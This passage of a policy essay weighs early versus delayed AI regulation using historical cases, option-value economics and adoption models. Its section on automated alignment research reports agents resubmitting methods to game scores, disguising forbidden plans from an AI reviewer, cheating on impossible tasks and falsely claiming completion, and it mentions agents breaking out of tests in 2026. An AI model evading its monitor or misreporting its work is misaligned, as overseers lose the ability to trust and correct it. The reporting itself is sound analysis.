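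Four in 88 is a little under 5 percent, but the share of all early regulations that were unnecessary is unknown. The 88 cases are complaints that reached print, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. The percentage also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Among the 32 cases with a firm verdict on whether the danger was real, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated each of them, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, more than half.

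It is also much harder to show that something is harmless than to leave the question open. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Researchers who expect proof of harmlessness before they count a false alarm will find few, however many there are.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized the original version of the analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but argued that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". For example, he said they treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and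 Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

The study also leaves out whether the government chose a good measure, which matters greatly for AI. It covers only whether the danger existed. Steam engines did damage roads, people did copy music, and police could have lost access to calls, so none of the three badly fitting laws would count as a false alarm. Premise 4 requires knowing enough to choose a useful safeguard, which is much harder than knowing that a problem is real.

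### The vaccine that nobody needed

The swine flu case shows how a false alarm can do harm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Government scientists knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million people got the vaccine before the government suspended the programme. The epidemic never came. The vaccine seemed to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, from less than one in a million to between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

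According to the figures that Hansen and Tickner collected, the programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If the vaccine could have prevented all of a similar loss, the programme would have been worth its cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6 percent. If it could have prevented only half, the chance would have had to be above about 12 percent. This calculation counts only money, but it makes Ford's decision look reasonable given what he knew.

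One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested a more cautious option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was clearer evidence of a pandemic. That would have kept most of the benefit of early preparation while avoiding injections that couldn't be undone. But the head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long once people started falling ill. His concern had some basis, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the available doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

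Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can catch over-regulation quickly. The swine flu and maize decisions support this, since each was shown to be unnecessary within about a year. But the saccharin label lasted from 1977 until 2000, and American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. Both mistakes cost fairly little, partly because shoppers and food companies had alternatives. A long-lasting mistake about a technology with no good substitute would cost more.

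### The California report and path dependence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses history to support early attention to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable models. The report claims that early choices about technology and policy limit what people can easily do later, an effect called path dependence, but it does not endorse any particular law.

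Bommasani and colleagues' main example is Internet security. By 1976 a computing journal had documented 339 computer-related crimes and warned that most operating systems were weak. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the Internet, but it copied itself out of control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the underlying weaknesses remained as the Internet opened to commercial use. They conclude that the flaws became locked in and that the opportunity to secure the foundations had passed.

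The report shows that experts warned early and that the flaws lasted, but not that a feasible early rule would have produced a secure Internet. The routing case gives some reason to doubt that it would have. The report's damage estimate is also imprecise. It puts the yearly cost to the United States at "millions of dollars", but the same passage puts consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP. Even the lower percentage is about $260 billion in an economy of roughly $29 trillion. Some of those losses must come from weak passwords and unpatched software, which a better original design would not have prevented.

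Two other case studies are mainly about hidden evidence. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research that linked smoking to disease, and energy companies had internal projections of climate change. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of similar motives. They also briefly cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as cases where rules supported both innovation and public trust.

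The tobacco case shows that an early rule can block a better one. Some American states tried to respond forcefully to the harm from smoking, but weaker federal rules overrode them. If early policy choices persist, early mistakes do too, and CALEA and the Locomotive Acts fit this pattern as well as the Internet does. Path dependence makes early choices matter more, but it gives no reason to expect them to be good.

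### Which parts of the history carry over to AI

Companies selling AI, like those that sold leaded petrol, hold much of the evidence about their product's harms, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. But most proposed AI rules have no target as clear as leaded petrol, a single product containing a known poison that regulators could simply tell companies to leave out.

A few companies make the leading AI models, just as a few companies made CFCs. Montreal's negotiators could also set limits in tonnes of named chemicals. Bommasani and colleagues discuss two possible measures for AI, the amount of computing used to train a model and the number of people who use it. They call such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number. A law with a fixed computing threshold and no way to change the measure or the number would be more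 like the Locomotive Act's rules for steam engines than like Montreal.

Asilomar seems the most natural comparison, since researchers themselves raised the alarm, and Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the containment levels used in biology. But the NIH could refuse money to a laboratory that ignored its guidelines, and universities depended on that money. The leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so a government that wants the same influence needs a law or some other way to put pressure on them.

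The laws that fit their technologies badly are worrying precedents for AI. "Locomotive" and "digital audio recording device" were reasonable categories until new inventions made them too broad or too narrow. Parson expects this problem with any technology as loosely defined as AI, and AI is changing faster than road vehicles did. Bommasani and colleagues found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the three months between their March 2025 draft and their final version. CALEA is the closest match for safeguards that give an overseer special access to a system, because someone else may learn to use that access.

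One argument for waiting is that developers can update the AI models they host, whereas nobody could repair every machine on the Internet of 1988. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that developers can test AI systems in isolation, but they think the principle of anticipating harm still applies. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 show that isolation can fail.

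### How much a few cases can prove

A writer can make early action look wise by choosing cases of ignored warnings. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on how governments might recognise conscious AI, draws on the Morris worm, the slow response to COVID-19, the birth of gene-edited babies and the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. In each case, governments acted too late or failed to act. The commentary omits the swine flu programme of 1976, in which officials recognised a warning and acted within weeks. An opponent of regulation could choose the cases of the red flag, the tape recorder and the saccharin label and be just as persuasive.

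Choosing cases this way can produce a false conclusion as well as a biased tone. The political scientist David Vogel studied prominent examples of health and environmental rules and found that Europe had overtaken the United States in strictness after about 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reached a different result using a sample of 100 risks chosen to be representative. Between 1970 and 2004, Europe and the United States regulated about a third of the risks equally strictly throughout, and only 5 percent showed the reversal that Vogel described. Wiener and colleagues say that they and Vogel both attribute the disagreement mainly to how they chose their cases.

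The six cases here are not a representative sample either. They are well known because something memorable happened, and an early rule that prevented an accident rarely becomes famous. Even if the five early measures were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can choose a useful measure before the science is settled, and CALEA shows that a safeguard can work as designed and still create a serious weakness. To learn how often each happens, researchers would need something like the sample of 100 risks, with a record of how each rule turned out. Wiener and colleagues measured how early and how strictly governments acted, but not whether they were right to do so.

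## When waiting is the better choice

Premise 5 is that acting early and wrongly does less harm than acting late, and a handful of historical cases can't show how often that is true. Economists have studied the more general question of when people should delay an irreversible decision because they expect to learn more.

### What a delay can be worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between developing a wilderness now and preserving it for the time being. Development is irreversible, and people will later know more about what the untouched wilderness is worth. The paper shows that preserving it for now has a value beyond the wilderness's expected benefits, because people can then act on what they learn. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept that,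 unlike this one, depends on people disliking risk.

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that might run through public forest. It proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often.

Suppose that routing the road through the forest saves 10 million francs, and that the forest will be worth either 2 million or 16 million to the next generation, with equal chances. Its average value is 9 million, so a planner who cuts the trees down now can expect to gain 1 million. If the planner instead waits until people know the forest's value, the road will go through the forest only if the forest is worth 2 million, for a gain of 8 million. The average gain from waiting is therefore 4 million, so waiting is the better choice as long as the delay costs less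 than 3 million.

This result is secure for all-or-nothing choices. When the decision is how much to build, expecting to learn more doesn't always favour holding back.

Other economists applied the same reasoning to companies. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that most investments can be delayed and that firms can't recover the money once they have spent it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the argument in a 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. It was unclear how their concept of option value related to the earlier one in environmental economics, so Fisher (1997), who had helped originate the earlier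 concept, took up the question in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In both traditions, a project can be worth more than it costs and still be worth delaying.

### Harm that lasts and rules that last

Arrow and Fisher were worried about irreversible harm, so option value favoured protecting the wilderness. When Dixit and Pindyck wrote about money that nobody could get back once it was spent, option value favoured waiting to spend it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

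Both regulating AI and choosing not to can have effects that are hard to reverse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, and a legislature that passes a detailed statute may find it nearly as hard to withdraw. Holding back either one keeps a choice open, so wanting to "keep our options open" isn't by itself a reason to regulate or to refrain. Someone who makes that argument also needs to show which mistake would be harder to reverse, and how much harm it would do in the meantime.

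### A rule for choosing when to act

The five premises combine into one calculation. Suppose a safeguard costs c to build now and k times c to add later, where k is the retrofit ratio. The safeguard will prove necessary with probability p, and if it does, a version built now will fit the problem with probability q. Going without a working safeguard until the later date does harm h, measured in the same units as the cost.

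People who wait pay nothing if the need never arises. If it does arise, they suffer the harm and then pay the higher price, so their average cost is p(kc + h). People who act early always pay c. If the safeguard is necessary but theirs doesn't fit, they suffer the harm and pay for a replacement as well, which makes their average cost c + p(1 − q)(kc + h). Acting early is cheaper when

p × q × (k × c + h) > c.

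The left-hand side is what early action saves on average, and the right-hand side is what it costs. For example, a safeguard might cost 10 units now, have a 40 percent chance of being necessary, and prevent 5 units of harm in the meantime.

| Retrofit ratio (k) | Chance that an early version fits (q) | Average saving from acting early | Cost of acting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
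| 5 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 10 | act early |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 | wait |
| 5 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 10 | wait |

The last row shows that a high retrofit ratio isn't enough to justify early action, because premise 4 can outweigh premise 3. If the designers are more likely than not to build the wrong safeguard, waiting is slightly better even though a safeguard costs five times as much to add later.

Option value is easiest to see when a safeguard built early is sure to fit, its cost never rises, and nothing goes wrong in the meantime. Building it early then costs 10, while waiting costs 4 on average, because there is a 60 percent chance that it will never be needed. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 6.

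So far, the worst that a mistaken safeguard can do is waste the money spent on it. Some rules go on doing harm because nobody can get them repealed, as with the American wiretap law. Let r be the cost of being stuck with a rule that is unnecessary or doesn't fit. This happens with probability 1 − pq, so acting early is better only when

p × q × (k × c + h) > c + (1 − p × q) × r.

In the first row of the table, early action is ahead by 7.6, and the chance of a useless rule is 68 percent. The advantage disappears once r exceeds about 11, only a little more than the safeguard's original price. If legislators reliably repealed half of the useless rules before they did any damage, r could be as high as 22 before the advantage disappeared. If the harm from waiting were 100 instead of 5, early action would be better until r reached about 56. Whether premise 5 is true depends on the sizes of these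 two irreversible losses, and no general argument can settle it.

Preparation can be worth paying for even when the safeguard itself isn't. Suppose a cheap early step, like fitting larger radiators ahead of a heat pump, cuts the retrofit ratio from 5 to 2. Someone who has decided to wait then pays 10 on average instead of 22, so the step is worth up to 12 to them, more than the whole safeguard costs today. It is worth less to someone in the first row who would otherwise have built the safeguard at once, at an average cost of 14.4. They gain at most 4.4 by preparing and waiting instead. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* recommends a similar approach for governments, which is to build the capacity to govern AI now, while so much remains uncertain.

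When an AI model runs on its developer's own computers, adding a new filter may cost about the same now or later. With k at 1 and the other figures from the first row, acting early is better only if the harm in the meantime would exceed about 21, or twice the cost of the filter. The argument for acting now then has to rest on that harm, because waiting doesn't make the filter more expensive.

### What the rule leaves out

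Collingridge would object that nobody knows p or q for a new technology. That is often true, so the rule shouldn't be used to produce a single confident answer. But it can still show where people disagree. For example, two people may agree that retrofits are expensive and disagree only about whether anyone knows what to build.

The rule also assumes that by the later date people will know whether they need the safeguard, and that the one they build then will fit the problem. If the fault stays hidden, as Log4j's did for eight years, people take on the disadvantages of waiting without learning whether they need the safeguard. The rule also includes only two dates, whereas a real government can reconsider every year while the retrofit ratio slowly rises.

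Later costs usually count for less than present ones because money set aside earns interest. If the retrofit in the first row comes ten years from now and interest is 5 percent a year, the saving from early action falls from 17.6 to about 11.4, so early action is still better, but only slightly.

The costs and harms may also fall on different people. Suppose that k is 2, q is 0.8 and the harm from waiting is 20. Society gains by acting early, which costs 10 and saves 12.8 on average. But a developer that pays for the safeguard and bears none of the harm would save only 6.4 on average, so it waits. Better information alone won't change that decision, because waiting is in the developer's interest.

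Finally, the rule uses averages, which suit harms that people can recover from. If AI killed everyone, safeguards could not be retrofitted afterward. Even a small chance of that would make h enormous, and the answer would then depend almost entirely on a probability that experts can't agree on.

### How slowly a risky technology should spread

The most developed economic model of AI timing, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), addresses the related question of how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. The model divides the economy into many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

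A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output now > chance of a disaster × rate at which it would arrive × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the expected damage falls while the new technology's advantage grows. More sectors should therefore adopt it over time. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. When it struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and each would suffer damage worth between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

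Most of that adoption comes late. Under their formula, with the same figures, only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 29 percent after 30. By then the chance of a disaster has fallen from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, adoption should be even slower and take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, so being unable to stop using it would be worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little. The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output it gains, faster growth means that the sector should adopt sooner.

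Companies will move faster than this if they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore, would correct both problems, but a government would need detailed knowledge to set it. As a simpler policy, Acemoglu and Lensman propose temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and leaving the rest free to use it.

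Acemoglu and Lensman call their numbers a simple example and say that estimates of the key quantities are hugely uncertain, so the figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as advice. They also note that faster adoption can become the best course if regulation can prevent misuse. Slow adoption is therefore partly a substitute for safeguards, and a society that builds good safeguards early has less reason to delay adopting AI.

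### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger simply because time passes. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about the wilderness in their model. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this kind of learning independent, because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) thinks the assumption is wrong for much of AI. In his model, society learns about harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes it more likely to find out. He compares this with "lab learning", where researchers can find the harm before anyone adopts the technology.

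His model has two periods. Adopting AI everywhere brings a benefit b in each period, and does damage d if AI turns out to be harmful. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. If the planner can't learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. But if full use reveals any harm and AI can be withdrawn, a planner who sees a 45 percent chance of harm should adopt it everywhere. The expected loss in the first period is 0.35. In the second, the planner keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which is worth 0.495 on average after discounting, more than the first-period loss.

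The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the same figures with Gans's equations. That level depends heavily on the kind of learning and on whether anyone can reverse the decision.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Use reveals harm, AI can be withdrawn | Use reveals harm, AI can't be withdrawn | Lab finds half of harms, AI can't be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
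| 20% | full | full | full | full |
| 30% | full | full | 59% | none |
| 35% | none | full | 46% | none |
| 45% | none | full | none | none |

When AI can't be withdrawn, learning by use makes an optimistic planner more careful and a moderately pessimistic one more willing to try AI. At 30 percent, the planner would have adopted AI everywhere without this learning, but now holds back to avoid being stuck with it. At 35 percent, the planner would have rejected AI, but now tries it in a little under half of its possible uses to learn more about it.

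*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of this work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. That seems right, since laboratory tests can't show how a generation of pupils will respond to AI. But the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests and training, so developers could learn about that danger before release. Both kinds of learning depend on someone examining the evidence, and no one read OpenAI's records of the Medicare break-in for almost two months.

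The model also makes full adoption look more attractive than it is, because it compresses everything that happens before the harm is noticed into a single period. Wider use brings the first report of a fault sooner but doesn't reduce the number of times the fault occurs before then. A limited trial with people watching for faults can reveal the same harm with far fewer victims.

In an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepted that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman would let the least dangerous sectors adopt AI first. Although their model and Gans's often lead to opposite conclusions, all three economists would allow early use where a mistake would do limited damage.

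They differ more over what to do about the dangerous uses. In a separate paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is too diffuse for victims to trace or too large for any company to compensate.

Gans also treats investments that limit future damage as a kind of insurance. They may reduce the need to learn quickly, because discovering a harm in time matters less when the harm does less damage. One of his examples is a digital library whose records carry unalterable time stamps, so that people could later tell a genuine historical document from an AI forgery. Such a library has to exist before the forgeries are common. Under the rule, its retrofit ratio is infinite, because no amount of money in 2035 can give a document a genuine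 time stamp from 2026.

### Leaving the work to people with better tools

Even if people know enough to begin now, those who work later may do the same job better or with fewer resources. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of work on threats to humanity's survival depends on when people do it. One of the five considerations he identified favours later work.

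Someone working two years before a danger arrives has a much clearer idea of what would help than someone working twenty years before it, so a good deal of very early work is wasted. This is the prediction half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early on, applied to research instead of regulation.

The other considerations favour an early start for particular kinds of work. A field's course is easier to set before many people have committed to a direction. People who improve their own skills early can use them for longer. Growing the field early has a similar advantage, since someone who spends a year persuading two people to work on the problem for ten years each has turned one year of work into twenty. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. Six four-month experiments that must run in sequence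 take two years, however many researchers are hired.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, improving their abilities and building up the field, and leave more of the direct research for later decades. That decade ended in 2024, so by his timetable, direct work on specific dangers should already be taking a larger share of the effort. He also expected this work to last for decades. If advanced AI arrives sooner, early recruitment will have less time to produce results.

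A newer reason to wait is that future AI systems, if they can do research, might solve problems in weeks that would take people years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They think this would follow even if computing power stopped growing in the near term and AI systems did not speed up their own improvement.

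The speed that makes AI help attractive would also bring problems faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, a race for resources in space and the moral status of digital beings. Each would require decisions that are hard to reverse, and the problems would arrive in quick succession. They accept that some problems can be left to advanced AI, but conclude that these challenges "cannot always be delegated to future AI systems".

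### What automated researchers can already do

By August 2026 there was direct evidence that AI can do some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working with Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deceiving users, flattering them and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

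Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

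For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test hidden from the agents. The methods selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

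The comparison favours the agents because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and could learn from each failure, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Luck will also somewhat inflate the best of 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison.

The agents' low cost may matter more than who won. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers used for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. If safety research becomes this cheap, k could fall below 1, and a safeguard would cost less later than it does now. With k at 0.5 and the other figures from the first row of the earlier table, acting early would be worthwhile only if the harm in the meantime exceeded about 26.

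In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had all of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than the hidden tests in the main study. Still, waiting would require one generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and this trial is a small example of that.

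### Work that better tools can't speed up

Some opportunities to act will be gone before better AI tools arrive. If a company publishes a model's weights in 2027, a better AI system in 2030 can't recall them. Rival companies or countries may also be more willing to accept a common limit before they know who will be ahead. Once one of them has a clear lead, it has more to lose by agreeing, and better analysis won't change that.

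AI also speeds up only part of a long job. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months of research and 24 months of consultation, voting and manufacturing. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to just over 25. If a century of progress fit into a decade, the three years that the European Union needed to pass its AI Act would contain what used to be thirty years of technological change. Legislators could use AI for drafting, but much of the time is spent reaching agreement between people with different interests.

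Safety research may speed up less than research on making AI more capable. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each trial took half an hour on one processor. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for several days, so each trial would take days too. Developers can usually see much sooner whether a system has become better at its job. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, could therefore fall behind capability even as it improves.

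### Whether the tools can be trusted

Asking AI systems to make AI safe works only if people can rely on the answers. The agents in the August study broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those cases, an agent simply resubmitted a method it had already tried, to try for a higher score by chance. More worryingly, in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from this cheating, but the 39 cases include only the cheating they detected, and they note that the agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

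Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could badly mislead people even if no AI system intends to. Experts can check the answers to some tasks, such as mathematical proofs. On other tasks, human judgement is systematically unreliable, and deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe to release involves many tasks of this kind. An agent trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, because training removes the ones they notice.

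Their second concern is that combining studies can make evidence look stronger than it is if the studies share an assumption. Suppose that ten studies each have an even chance of clearing a dangerous AI system. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose that they share an assumption about how AI systems behave, that there is a 10 percent chance the assumption is wrong, and that every study will clear the system if it is. The chance that all ten clear it rises to about one in ten. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share such assumptions, and there may be too many of these studies for people to check.

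Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible programming tasks and, in 29 percent of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. People can catch most such errors today. In other sciences, later experiments tend to expose a mistake that everyone missed, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that with a sufficiently dangerous AI system, people might discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

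The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can measure, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also found that when agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The agents needed several good measures of each fault, and people had to choose and validate those measures first.

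As a rough rule, it is reasonable to leave finding a better correction for a fault to future AI systems if the fault already has reliable tests and does little harm in the meantime. Discovering new faults and learning how to measure them are poor candidates for delay, because automated research can't reduce a fault that nobody knows how to measure. Making sure that the first AI systems that do research are honest is also a poor candidate, because people would rely on those systems to check everything that came after.

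## The objection that AI rules are premature

Whether acting early is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody has measured for AI, so well-informed people can reach opposite conclusions. Economists disagreed publicly about this in July 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a three-paragraph statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The signatories called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

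The economist Andrew McAfee has written about technology with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the letter's organisers, for 15 years, but he declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he accepts that AI will become far more powerful. He objects to the guardrails, which he calls upstream governance, meaning rules for a technology whose harms nobody has yet observed. He argues that the harms may turn out to be small, existing institutions may cope, and some of the new rules may be bad ideas. In his own version of the statement, he still tells leaders to act now, but by building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

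This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a government that builds the capacity to respond is also doing early structural work, spending money now on a need that may never arise. McAfee rejects premise 4, that present knowledge is enough to choose useful safeguards, only for particular rules. One of his readers replied that Congress has done nothing about social media's harm to children in well over a decade, and it is hard to see how better information would have made it respond quickly.

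John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, sees no need to act before the effects of AI appear. He argued in a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that "one can react to these things in real time".

These replies reflect two broader positions. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, that anyone who wants to stop them must show serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they come up. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore prefer measures that make society more resilient under many forecasts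 to restrictions that make sense only if superintelligence is near.

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks within months, which contradicts part of that forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all early rules. In November 2025 they published a list of points they agreed on with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Both groups supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to be better able to follow what the industry is doing.

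### Nobody can yet specify the right rule

Cochrane argues that the unpredictability of AI is not a good reason to regulate it, because regulators can't foresee the consequences either. He makes this argument in an earlier essay, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* excerpts, where he agrees with Daron Acemoglu's warning that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences.

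The signatories of "We Must Act Now" come close to conceding this. Tom Cunningham, another organiser, described the present situation as "driving in the fog". *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five common measures of how exposed a job is to AI. Some use records of what workers do with chatbots, while others rely on judgements about what AI could do in principle. The results differ most for the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. If Congress gave retraining money to workers in "highly exposed" jobs today, the choice of measure would largely determine who got it.

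The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that knowledge would arrive eventually, if too late. Companies may replace an AI model before researchers have finished studying its effects, leaving them with evidence about older models. This weakens the case for waiting, which makes sense only if researchers can catch up. They probably can for harms that change little from one model to the next, such as fraud with cloned voices, but perhaps not for the behaviour of the most capable agents.

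Ignorance is also a much stronger objection to some rules than to others. Legislators have to know what is safe before they can set a safety standard, but they only have to know what to ask to require disclosure from companies. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026, contains several disclosure measures, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The Department of Labor would name at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, publish forecasts of employment in each for two, four and eight years ahead, and later score their accuracy. Employers announcing mass layoffs would have to state whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate what share of the job losses it caused.

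Cochrane thinks the world already has enough research on AI, and asks what market failure prevents more of it. He may be right about academic papers. But a company that lays off staff or finds that its AI agent has got into somebody else's computer knows things that economists can't discover independently, and it has little reason to publish them. Economists have long considered such private information a market failure. His own policy also depends on disclosure, because governments can't react in real time to incidents they hear about months later, as Services Australia did with the Medicare break-in.

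### Rules that miss their target

Legislators may know that a danger is real and still describe it badly, as Parliament did with steam engines. A good recent example for critics of early AI rules is SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

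Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. DeepSeek estimated that the computing used to train V3 cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, but V3 was far below both of the bill's thresholds.

| | Calculations used in training | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | more than 10²⁶ | more than $100 million to train the model |
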